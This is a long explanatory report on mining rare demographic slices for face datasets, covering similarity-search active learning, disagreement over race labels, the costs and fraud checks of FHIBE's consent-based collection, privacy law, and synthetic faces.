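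The TALISMAN experiments covered rare slices such as motorcycles at night and pedestrians in the rain. The seed sets had about 350 images, with ten objects from the rare slice for every 100 of the same type outside it. Compared with other active learning methods, TALISMAN raised average precision by about 5 to 14 points on the rare slices and by 2 to 4 points on the whole test set. The gains grew in later rounds as the detector's embeddings improved. Graph cut ignores variety but did best on motorcycles and bicycles at night, so the best balance between resemblance and variety depends on the data.

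On another dataset, PASCAL VOC, the method raised average precision on boats and bottles by 8 to 10 points over uncertainty sampling. The researchers had made the two classes scarce in the seed set but left the remaining images in the pool, so the test shows that the method can correct an unbalanced seed set. It is weaker evidence that the method can find something rare everywhere. Kothawade and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs a reasonable embedding.

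### Searching only near the labelled examples

Scoring every image in each round is slow when the pool holds billions of them. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) scores only the nearest neighbours of images already labelled. Each newly labelled image adds its own neighbours, so the search can spread outwards from the starting examples.

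Each search started with five examples of a rare concept and 95 other images. In each round, a simple classifier on top of a fixed embedding chose the 100 images most likely to show the concept, and these were labelled, up to a total of 2,000. The table averages the results over all the concepts in each dataset.

| | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the pool | 639,906 | 6,816,296 |
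| Rare concepts tested | 450 | 153 |
| Share of the pool showing each concept | 0.11% to 0.20% | 0.002% to 0.09% |
| Recall, scoring the whole pool | 74.5% | 35.1% |
| Recall, scoring neighbours only | 74.2% | 35.1% |
| Share of the pool scored | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Computing time, whole pool | 43 seconds | 285 seconds |
| Computing time, neighbours only | 12 seconds | 82 seconds |

Scoring only the neighbours saved computing time without reducing recall. Choosing likely examples reduced the number of labels needed. An average ImageNet concept had about 1,280 images, and labelling 2,000 images turned up about 950 of them, a precision of roughly 47%. Finding as many at random would have taken about 475,000 labels.

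Finding more examples did not give a better classifier. Uncertainty sampling found only 57% of the examples of each ImageNet concept, but its classifiers had an average precision of 0.695, against 0.692 for the method that found 74%. Labelling the whole pool gave 0.699, and 2,000 random labels gave 0.436. A team that needs a training set might therefore prefer uncertainty sampling once the search has found the right area, while a team that needs as many examples of the slice as possible should label the likeliest ones.

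The low recall on OpenImages has several likely causes. The largest concept had 6,817 images, so 2,000 labels could have found less than a third of them. The dataset's labels were also incomplete, and the researchers counted an image without a label as a miss. Finally, the images of some concepts were scattered across the embedding. The search worked much better for "monster truck" than for "electric blue" or "meal". A demographic group could be scattered too if faces cluster by lighting or pose, and a search from five portraits might then never reach most of it.

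Coleman and colleagues also ran the method on 10 billion publicly shared images, paying annotators to label selected images during the search. With 1,500 labels, uncertainty sampling scored 0.504 when it searched only the neighbours and 0.508 when it searched the whole pool. Restricting the search to the neighbours cut the time to choose each batch from several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor cores to seconds on one computer. At this scale, labelling the images judged most likely to be positive gave poor classifiers, probably because many were near-duplicates.

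### Changing the starting points in every round

A search can stay close to its first examples, much as uncertainty sampling can overlook a group missing from the seed set. If the five starting examples of a slice all come from one cluster of similar images, the search may use all its labels without reaching the slice's other clusters. Researchers call this the missed cluster effect.

*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) tried to avoid overfitting the initial decision boundary by changing the starting points of the search in every round. The method selects ten labelled examples from each class, called anchors, that are as different from each other as possible. It then retrieves the 50 nearest unlabelled neighbours of each anchor and runs any active learning strategy on only those neighbours. With two classes, this is at most 1,000 examples, however large the pool.

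They tested it on text. Each loop started with 100 labelled texts, including five from each rare class, and labelled 25 more per round until it reached 5,000 labels or had run for six hours. The table shows results for Amazon texts about agriculture, which were 0.09% of the pool, using uncertainty sampling and BERT. The scores measure how well the classifier detected the rare class over the course of the loop, and are compared at the same number of labels.

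| Texts considered in each round | Time spent choosing texts | Labels after six hours | Score on rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of varied anchors (AnchorAL) | 4 minutes | 3,700 | 64.9 |
| 10,000 random texts | 29 minutes | 3,600 | 54.3 |
| Neighbours of every labelled text | 85 minutes | 3,200 | 63.7 |
| Whole pool | 6 hours | 475 | not comparable |

Choosing from the whole pool would have made an annotator wait about 24 minutes for each batch of 25 texts, including the time to retrain the model. AnchorAL took about two seconds to choose a batch.

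AnchorAL's advantage over Coleman and colleagues' method is mostly shorter waiting time. With the same number of labels, the two scored similarly on this task, and Coleman and colleagues' method scored slightly higher on two of the other three tasks. The anchors still matter, since the rare-class score over a longer run fell from 73.5 to 33.6 when Lesci and Vlachos replaced the neighbours with a random subset of about the same size.

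### Retrieving faces to match a balanced dataset

In *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification*, Ramachandran and Rattani (2024) used a search to build a whole training set of faces. Their query set was FairFace, the racially balanced dataset of about 100,000 photographs, and their pool was about 50 million unlabelled faces from two other collections. They computed embeddings with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that matching images and texts have similar embeddings.

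They first removed near-duplicates from the pool, then retrieved fewer than five close matches for each FairFace photograph. This left about 500,000 photographs, which an image quality filter cut to about 200,000. They used CLIP to guess 40 attributes for each face, such as "young" or "beard", and trained a network to give similar embeddings to faces with the same attributes. They then used labelled FairFace photographs to fit a simple gender classifier to those embeddings. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with race as the demographic attribute, for training sets of different sizes.

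| Photographs in training set | Average | Lowest group | Highest group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 13.0 |
| 50,000 | 89.8 | 78.0 | 95.0 | 17.0 |
| 100,000 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 96.1 | 16.0 |
| 200,000 | 91.4 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |

Adding more photographs with a roughly balanced mix of groups improved accuracy for every group. The worst and best groups both gained 7.6 points, so the gap between them was the same at the end as at the start.

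The experiment doesn't show whether the search helped, because Ramachandran and Rattani compared training methods and sizes but never compared the retrieved photographs with the same number drawn at random from the 50 million. A network of the same design, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on FairFace's real labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% and a gap of 7.6 points. Developers who already have a labelled, balanced dataset should try training this way before mining millions of faces to match it.

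Removing duplicates before the search could also widen differences between groups, as it did for gender in Slyman and colleagues' tests. Their alternative deduplication method sometimes produced smaller differences than training on the full dataset.

Retrieval from example datasets is now routine at a much larger scale. For the general image model described in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), the developers retrieved about 143 million images from a pool of 2 billion. They left out an earlier pipeline's step for rebalancing concepts. Any group missing from the example datasets is likely to be scarce in images retrieved this way.

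### Searching with words

Models such as CLIP also let a team search with a written description instead of example images. The model turns a phrase such as "an older woman with dark skin" into an embedding and ranks the pool by similarity to it. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) describes such a system for traffic images, in which users list the objects they want in plain language and several detectors look for them. It also describes VLMine, which has a model describe each image in words and selects rare images by keyword frequency.

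In the largest such effort on people, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of 199.9 million people in LAION-400M's captioned web images. To find training examples for seven racial and ethnic categories, they searched the captions for related countries and terms. Three vision-language models then labelled a million images per category, and they kept only the images on which all three models agreed. A classifier trained on a balanced sample of these was 87.4% accurate on held-out images.

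A team could use such labels to look up members of a group without running a new search, though the researchers release them only on request. The researchers detected whole people in images 256 pixels square and kept any person at least 30 pixels across, so many of the faces would be too small for training. The labels record only how a model classified people's appearance.

Girrbach and colleagues also tried accepting a racial label only when the classifier was confident, which raised the share of people labelled White. If a team used a strict threshold to search for other groups, it would improve precision but miss more members of those groups.

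A team has to know which slice the model fails on before searching for that slice. Several recent methods look for such slices in labelled data, and they are often tested on blond men in CelebA.

- *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) looks for errors that lie close together in the embedding. Every sampled face in the slice it found among blond people was male.
- *DEXTER* (2025) finds words that strongly activate the classifier for a given answer, then uses CLIP to pick out images that match those words.
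- *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) has people choose the attributes in advance and uses CLIP to label them.
- *CB-SLICE* (2026) describes errors by combinations of concepts. On Waterbirds, it traced mistakes on landbirds to the water background together with other features, such as the absence of forest.

These methods reveal only failures that appear in the labelled data, so a group missing from that data will not show up as a cluster of errors.

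### Whether the search works equally well for every group

The most direct evidence comes from Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. They used CLIP to rank several thousand captions by their similarity to each of 4,614 web images. The table shows how often an image's own caption was among the top ten.

| Group | Images | Own caption in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,950 | 63.1% |
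| Women | 1,617 | 59.1% |
| Lighter skin | 3,166 | 59.9% |
| Darker skin | 318 | 62.3% |
| Babies and children | 350 | 74.0% |
| Adults aged 30 to 64 | 1,509 | 55.9% |
| People 65 and over | 128 | 71.1% |
| White | 2,231 | 59.5% |
| Black | 194 | 58.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 16 | 75.0% |

Rare groups did not consistently do worse. The advantage for men is slightly larger than sampling error, and the oldest and youngest groups did much better than adults, who were far more common. The difference between skin tones is within sampling error, and the Middle Eastern figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 21 points. Garcia and colleagues suggest that darker-skinned people may do well because captions mention their skin tone more often. A word search for a group may therefore work best on photographs whose captions describe the person's appearance, and miss those captioned, for example, "woman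 at a bus stop".

Matching one image to its caption is easier than finding every member of a group, so this test is only a rough guide to mining. A second kind of test checks whether a neutral search returns one group too often. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) uses Skew@100, the largest value of |log(share of the top 100 results ÷ share of the pool)| among the groups, averaged over many searches. A search with no skew scores zero. If half of the pool are women but only 20 of the top 100 results for "a person in a suit" are, the skew is |log(0.2 ÷ 0.5)|, or 0.92. The measure doesn't work for very rare groups. The top 100 results would often include nobody from a group that makes up 1 in 200 of the pool, and the skew would then be infinite. A team would have to look at several thousand results instead.

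A pool can also lose images of a group before the search begins. Developers often keep only the web images whose CLIP embeddings are similar to those of their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined this filter on 12.8 billion captioned images, of which it keeps about 30%. The filter was more likely to discard data related to older women, younger men, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries, and some of these groups were already under-represented in the unfiltered data.

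Suppose a slice makes up 0.5% of the unfiltered images, and the filter keeps 20% of the slice but 30% of all images. The slice then makes up 0.33% of the filtered pool, and a team would have to label 600,000 randomly chosen images instead of 400,000 to find 2,000 members of the slice. Searching the unfiltered images avoids this loss, but it also brings back captions that don't match their pictures.

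### The work that remains for people

People still have to decide who belongs to the slice, and they often disagree. Garcia and colleagues had three workers label each person in their images. All three agreed on gender for 92.5% of people, on whether skin was lighter or darker for 80%, on ethnicity for 51%, and on a six-point skin-tone scale for only 27%. In the LAION study, two people agreed with each other about race only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier. If annotators disagree about who belongs to a slice, the precision of a search for it is uncertain. A team should write its definition and test it on a few hundred photographs before searching the pool.

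Someone must also collect the first examples. If the slice is 1 in 200, finding five by chance takes about 1,000 labels, and finding 20 takes about 4,000. Five photographs from five sources are a better start than five from one photo shoot, because the search will return faces with similar lighting, poses and hairstyles to the examples.

Software can do only some of the checking. *Labeling Copilot* (Ganguly, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI agent that finds images, generates synthetic ones and labels them by combining several models. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the agent proposed an average of 14.2 objects per image, compared with 7.4 marked by people, and its final labels had an average precision of 37.1%.

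Building the test set can take more labels than mining the training examples. If accuracy on a slice is about 90%, measuring it to within two points takes about 860 test photographs from that slice. When the slice makes up 1 in 200 photographs, a team would have to label about 173,000 random photographs to find that many, roughly 35 times as many as it labelled to collect its 2,000 training examples. Using the search to collect the test set would take fewer labels, but the test set would then leave out the same unusual faces as the training set.

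A compromise is to divide the pool by search rank and label a random sample from each part. Suppose the top 50,000 photographs contain 4,500 of the slice's 5,000 members. Labelling about 9,600 of those photographs at random would yield about 860 members for the test. The other 500 members are spread over 950,000 photographs, so labelling 10,000 of those at random would find only about five. If the model is 90% accurate on the members the team can find, its accuracy on the whole slice could be anywhere from 81% to 91%.

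A team can also measure recall directly by adding known members of the slice to the pool and counting how many the search returns. It might add 100 photographs from a source it did not use for the query set. If the search returns 60 of them, recall is about 60%, give or take ten points, and the 40 it missed show which kinds of photograph to add to the query set.

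## What does it cost to build a balanced face dataset?

A balanced face dataset can cost from a few cents to more than $70 per image, depending mostly on whether its builders ask the people in the photographs for permission. Scraped photographs are free, so the main expense is paying people to label them. In the most careful build so far, consent, pay and checking cost about $758,500 for 10,318 images, and the median size of its narrowest demographic groups was still only nine images. Computer-generated faces are cheaper, but developers still need real faces to train the generators and check the results.

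### FairFace, a dataset of scraped photographs

FairFace, the racially balanced dataset used in several of the experiments described earlier, contains 108,501 faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) took most of them from YFCC-100M, a public collection of about 100 million images and videos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They used only pictures whose owners had chosen licences that allow altered versions and commercial use. The owner of a picture can grant such a licence whether or not the person in it agreed to appear in a dataset. Xiang and colleagues say many dataset builders overlook this.

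The dataset covers seven groups: White, Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern. Kärkkäinen and Joo also looked for Native Americans, Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, but found so few that they dropped those groups. They built the dataset in five steps.

1. They ran a face detector on photographs drawn at random from the whole collection and had people label the first 7,125 faces.
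2. They used those labels to estimate the mix of groups in each country's photographs.
3. They adjusted how many photographs to take from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the United States and Europe.
4. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. An answer stood if at least two of them agreed. If all three differed, three new workers tried, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the face if they disagreed too.
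5. They trained a model on the accepted labels, ran it on the same faces, and rechecked by hand every face where the model and the label differed.

The third step saves the most labels. Each group's equal share of the dataset is about 15,500 faces. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the faces in the whole collection and 40% of the faces in photographs from one country. Finding 15,500 members would take 775,000 labels with random sampling from the whole collection, but 38,750 with random sampling from that country's photographs. Sampling by location serves the same purpose as the similarity searches in the previous section, and a team can use it before it has any examples of the group. It works only for groups that are common in photographs from at least one location.

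Three workers judged each face, so the finished dataset required 325,503 judgements, not counting second rounds or discarded faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo do not report what they paid. If they had paid five cents per judgement, those 325,503 judgements would have cost about $16,300, or 15 cents per face.

### How models trained on FairFace performed on new photographs

To test the dataset, Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same kind of network separately on FairFace and three older datasets, then had each network classify the gender of about 21,000 new faces. The faces came from tweets posted in four countries, news photographs and a set of protest pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns compare 14 groups, one for each combination of gender and race.

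| Training set | Faces in it | Women | Men | Lowest group | Highest group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,000 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 87.3 | 99.1 | 11.8 |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 97.8 | 24.8 |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 95.8 | 30.5 |
| LFWA+ | 13,000 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 43.2 | 98.8 | 55.6 |

The accuracy gap between groups was half as large for models trained on FairFace as for those trained on the next best dataset, and FairFace also gave by far the highest accuracy on the worst group. Dataset size explains only part of this. Kärkkäinen and Joo got 92.6% overall accuracy from 9,000 FairFace images and 87.0% from all 200,000 CelebA images. Racial balance may not explain the rest, because CelebA contains only celebrities, while FairFace includes many ordinary people in small or awkwardly framed pictures. UTKFace, which Kärkkäinen and Joo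 also count as balanced, had twice FairFace's gap.

An accuracy gap of nearly 12 points remained even with FairFace. The model was least accurate for East Asian men and most accurate for Middle Eastern men, although the dataset has similar numbers of faces from both races.

The model did much worse at predicting race. It agreed with the annotators on 93% of White faces, 82% of Black faces, 38% of Southeast Asian faces and 25% of Latino faces. Random guessing among the seven categories would give 14%. Balanced training data did not make the model accurate for a category that people may also struggle to recognise by eye.

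### What a race label judged by eye records

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether datasets with the same racial categories assign the same people to those categories. They trained a separate race classifier on each of four datasets, including FairFace and the verification test sets BFW and RFW, and compared the classifiers' predictions. The classifier trained on BFW matched BFW's labels for 90% of faces but FairFace's labels for only 64%.

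Classifiers trained on different face datasets might disagree about race because the datasets follow different rules for assigning it, or because each dataset lacks faces like those in the others. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each of four datasets into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the datasets, the classifiers trained on thirds agreed with one another more than the classifiers trained on the four full datasets did, which points to different rules.

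They then collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups and measured how well the four classifiers agreed on each group's race. The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
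| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The differences are large, though the samples are small. The classifiers agreed about people who fit a common stereotype of a race and disagreed about many others. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets agree so well on who is Black because they all contain a narrow range of Black faces. A team could therefore pay for equal numbers of each race and still get almost no Ethiopians. FairFace's White category had the lowest agreement of any category in the four datasets, at 0.44, which may mean that it includes a wider range of people.

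Annotators can label skin tone instead of race, but they struggle with that too. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, had three non-experts label 11,500 faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-point scale used in Gender Shades. The annotators rarely all agreed whether a face was type III or type IV, so the researchers merged the two. The researchers call labelling large datasets by hand prohibitively expensive, and propose a cheaper way to check a dataset's balance. A team labels some of the images, trains a network to label the rest, and allows for the network's mistakes. If 5% of its "woman" labels are wrong, for example, the check changes a random 5% of them to "man", tests the balance again, and repeats this many times. The method does not correct for mistakes in the human labels used to train the network.

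### FHIBE, a dataset built with consent and pay

Sony AI built FHIBE, the test set used to link verification errors to changes of hairstyle, without judging race by eye. Sony hired companies to recruit people around the world, who signed consent forms, sent in photographs of themselves, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* tells annotators to label only visible physical traits and to avoid race and ethnicity. Median pay for the people in the photographs was 12 times the local minimum wage.

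Xiang and colleagues report buying 28,703 images and keeping 10,318, or 36%.

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Bought | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or breaking the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed as possible fraud | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | 1,814 |
| Kept | 10,318 |

Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the team randomly discarded some images when a group had more than the design required.

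Efforts to be fair were partly responsible for the fraud, in which some people apparently submitted pictures of others found online. The recruiting companies paid more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which made it more profitable to pretend to belong to those groups. Minimum wages may also have encouraged people to claim they lived in richer countries. The suspicious images more often showed people who were older, had lighter skin, or had European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them left even fewer images of some of the scarcest groups.

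Detecting fraud took a lot of manual work. In an automated search for copies on the web, 62% of the matches were false. After the main checks, reviewers searched by hand for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. At that rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 would also be online.

### Cost per image

The published costs below exclude the labor of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on FHIBE at least part-time over two to three years.

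| | Total | Per image kept |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the recruiting companies | $308,500 | $29.90 |
| Quality checks, legal services and data platform | $450,000 | $43.61 |
| Both | $758,500 | $73.51 |

Each image cost $10.75 to buy, but nearly two-thirds were discarded, which almost tripled the cost per image kept. A team that budgets for 10,000 images at the advertised price, without allowing for rejects, could therefore run out of money with fewer than 4,000 usable images.

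Salaries could easily exceed everything in the table. If the 25 people spent a quarter of their time on the project for two and a half years, at an assumed full-time salary of $150,000 a year each, their work would add about $2.3 million and bring the cost per image to about $300.

For comparison, Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a set of 61,940 photographs of objects from around the world that cost $1.08 per image, excluding researchers' time. FHIBE cost 28 times as much per image to collect, and 68 times as much with fixed expenses included. GeoDE has no human subjects, so its builders did not need consent forms, identity checks or self-reported ancestry. FHIBE also includes outlines of 28 types of body part and clothing, which a dataset made only for face recognition would not need.

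Sony planned for FHIBE to include about equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the dataset missed that target despite the expense. Hutiri and Hoag report that younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and those with lighter skin are under-represented. Most web-scraped sets over-represent people with lighter skin.

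Dividing the images by age band, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin tone gives 1,234 groups, with between 1 and 1,129 images each and a median of nine. People submitted about six images each, so nine images may show only one or two people. Without skin tone there are 322 groups, with a median of 31 images. For a model that is 90% accurate, 100 images of different people would measure accuracy to within about six points. Collecting 100 such images for each of the 1,234 groups would cost about $3.7 million at $30 per image, and probably more, because people in the rarest groups are the most expensive to find.

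The spending also continues after release. Anyone in FHIBE can withdraw consent at any time and keep the payment. Sony then has to verify the request, publish a new version without the images, and tell every user to delete the old one. It has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible.

### A test set is not a training set

FHIBE's terms forbid developers from training models on it, except to develop methods that detect or reduce bias. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, the project's leader, says the team did not want its detailed demographic labels used to train race or gender classifiers. Developers can therefore use FHIBE to see which groups a model performs poorly on, but they have to find training photographs elsewhere.

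Building a training set in the same way would cost far more. At $30 per image, a set the size of FairFace would cost about $3.2 million, and one the size of BUPT-Balancedface, the 1.25 million celebrity photographs used in the verification experiments, about $37 million. These estimates exclude fixed costs and staff. Larger orders might lower the price, but Xiang and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to collect data ethically at the scale needed for training.

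At that price, once a group's accuracy has stopped rising, a developer saves about $30 for every further photograph they decide not to buy.

### Withdrawn datasets and privacy lawsuits

VentureBeat's *Researchers find that labels in computer vision datasets poorly capture racial and ethnic diversity* describes a study by Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried of face datasets compiled over 43 years. As demand for data grew, researchers gradually stopped asking people for permission, and their datasets came to include photographs of children, as well as sexist and racist labels.

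Many of those datasets have since been withdrawn. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets of real faces used to train recognition systems. Three were always private. Of the other 13, ten are no longer distributed by their creators, including MS-Celeb-1M, VGGFace2 and CASIA-WebFace. Copies often still circulate, but major computer vision conferences now caution researchers against using withdrawn data.

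The two standard balanced tests for measuring accuracy gaps in face verification, RFW and BFW, also use photographs from withdrawn collections. Khan and Fu note that RFW draws on MS-Celeb-1M and BFW on VGGFace2. In *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024) refused to test on RFW because its source collection had been withdrawn. A team that builds on such a set may be unable to publish or repeat its results.

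A dataset meant to make face recognition fairer can still carry legal risk. IBM released Diversity in Faces for that purpose in January 2019, with about a million faces from YFCC-100M, the same collection that FairFace used. That March, NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not known about the dataset. In 2020, two Illinois residents sued IBM, and later Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which they said had obtained the dataset.

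The plaintiffs relied on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written permission before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 1% of a million scraped photographs each showed a different Illinois resident, claims would total at least $10 million, 13 times FHIBE's published cost. In October 2022, however, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

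FHIBE was designed to represent everyone and collected its images with consent, but Hutiri and Hoag report that it excluded residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California. They give no reason, but the developers may have been wary of these states' laws. The first three have laws specifically about biometric data, and California has a broad privacy law.

### Who bears the burden of targeted collection

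Closing a gap by collecting more faces from one group means asking that group to give up more privacy than others. In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had sought out people with darker skin and offered them $5 gift cards for face scans. Some workers said supervisors had sent them to approach homeless people in Atlanta and told them to present the scan as a game. Google said it wanted varied faces so that the Pixel 4 phone's face unlock would work for everybody, and it suspended the collection.

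The most obvious problem was the contractors' alleged methods, much of which consent and fair pay would have solved. Neither would address Xiang and colleagues' warning that collecting more data from marginalised groups can add to their "hypervisibility", meaning that institutions already watch them more closely than other people. The groups that police search for most often may gain little from being easier to recognise.

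The argument for collecting the data is that underrepresented groups are subject to face recognition whether or not they are in the training set, so leaving them out does not protect them from false matches. The strength of this argument depends on what the system is for. People who unlock their phones with their faces benefit directly from better accuracy and can choose whether to use the feature. Police can run someone's photograph through a database without giving them a choice. Fewer false matches would protect innocent people, but better recognition would also make it easier to track everyone in the group.

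A developer can reduce the burden by first checking whether the group needs more photographs. FHIBE's hairstyle finding led Xiang and colleagues to recommend making models robust to changes of hair, which doesn't require recruiting more people from the affected group. If the group does need more photographs, active learning could reduce the number of people a developer has to ask, provided that it selects the right ones.

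Builders also have to decide whom to leave out. FHIBE's team wanted the widest possible range of people but did not collect photographs of children because of the privacy risks, so the dataset can't be used to measure accuracy for anyone under 18. That gap matters because the FairFace model was only 83% accurate at classifying the gender of children under ten, compared with 94% to 98% for the older age groups.

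### European rules on using sensitive data to detect bias

A developer in the European Union needs a legal basis for recording group labels as well as for using photographs. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, such as a label marking a person as Black. It also generally forbids processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely. An ordinary photograph does not automatically count as biometric data, but the embedding that a face recognition system makes from it to identify someone does.

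The clearest exception to the prohibition is explicit consent, which FHIBE's consent forms rely on. This exception is of little use for a scraped dataset, because the developer usually has no way to contact the people in it.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act also allows providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them secure and not pass them on to others. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias, and keep a record of why it needed them.

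This permission did not cover most ordinary systems. For example, the Act does not treat a smile detector in a camera app as high-risk, so its developer could not rely on Article 10(5) to check whether it worked equally well for every ethnic group. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It kept the safeguards but extended the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that build them.

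The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include examining training data for bias, to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers therefore gained wider permission to look for accuracy gaps and more time before the law requires them to.

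The new article lifts the ban on using sensitive data for one purpose, but the developer still needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR to hold the photographs, including scraped ones. A provider that wants to keep a labelled test set for years would also have to reconcile that with the duty to delete the data once the bias is gone.

### Whether synthetic faces lower the bill

Generating faces avoids the cost of recruiting and paying subjects. Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite an estimate of $7,200 to render 100,000 faces from three-dimensional models, or about seven cents each, which they consider expensive. The cost per face is less than 1% of FHIBE's collection cost per image kept.

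Networks trained on generated faces are now nearly as accurate as those trained on real ones. The table shows results that Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected for networks of the same design, each trained on about half a million images. Accuracy is the average percentage over five standard verification tests.

| Training set | Kind of images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Real photographs scraped from the web | 94.7 |
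| VariFace | Generated | 94.1 |
| Vec2Face | Generated | 92.0 |
| DCFace | Generated | 89.6 |
| DigiFace-1M | Rendered from scans of 511 consenting people | 83.5 |

No synthetic set beat the real one at the same size, but developers can generate more images at little cost. A larger version of VariFace reached 95.7% accuracy, though its makers have not released it. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) also describes models trained only on synthetic faces as comparable with those trained on real photographs. An error rate near 5% is still high for fairly easy tests, and average accuracy is a poor measure of gaps between groups.

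Generated faces also tend to rely on scraped ones. DigiFace-1M avoids this by starting from consenting people, and it has the lowest accuracy in the table. *SynthFaces*, the balanced set described earlier with smaller gaps and lower overall accuracy, used about 50,000 embeddings of real people to learn what faces look like, then turned new embeddings into pictures with a generator called Arc2Face. Arc2Face was trained on WebFace42M, one of the ten real datasets that their authors no longer distribute. The generated images show no real person, but the consent problem remains in the generator's training data.

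A generator also has trouble producing varied faces for groups that were rare in its training data. The *SynthFaces* pipeline could produce equal numbers for every combination of race, age and gender, but many of the faces for the rare combinations were too alike. Removing the near-copies, along with other filtering, cut the number of identities from about 28,000 to 15,000 and made the age balance worse. Asking a general image generator for equal numbers of each group produced even less variety. On a measure of how far each face is from its nearest neighbour, where higher is more varied, these images scored 0.20 and the *SynthFaces* identities 0.75. The simplest way to balance the group counts can therefore fill the rare groups with versions of the same few people.

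Race labels are a problem for synthetic datasets too. *SynthFaces* measured balance with the FairFace classifier, and Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues used it to balance their own generated dataset. FairFace's classification errors, such as its trouble with Latino and Southeast Asian faces, can carry over to the new datasets.

Balance did help once the faces had been generated. On BFW, the accuracy gap was 4.3 points for a network trained on *SynthFaces* images, compared with 8.7 points for one trained on Vec2Face images and 6.8 points for one trained on another synthetic set, HyperFace. The *SynthFaces* network was deeper than the Vec2Face one and had more training images, so balance may not explain the whole difference. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues changed only the balance of a single generated set, DCFace. Differences between ethnic groups in false matches shrank, and average accuracy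 barely changed, from 84.0% to 84.2%. Training on the real photographs of CASIA-WebFace gave 92.1%. Generators have improved since that 2024 study, but recent studies rarely compare balanced synthetic faces with balanced real ones.

Testing is harder to do without real people. If a generator draws older Black women badly, a test made of its pictures may miss a system's mistakes on real older Black women. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* compares 12 synthetic datasets with seven real ones as tests of 24 recognition models. It warns that synthetic sets can contain identities that are hard to tell apart, too little variety within each identity, and demographic biases. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) used generated faces to measure bias but still checked the results against four sets of real photographs, including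 FairFace, BFW and RFW.

For now, a developer could save the most money by generating the training images and collecting real photographs for the test set. Half a million training images would cost about $36,000 at the rendering price. A test set with 860 photographs from each of eight groups would cost about $206,000 at FHIBE's collection price, and would be enough to measure an accuracy of 90% in each group to within about two percentage points. If each person supplied several photographs, the developer would need more photographs for the same precision.
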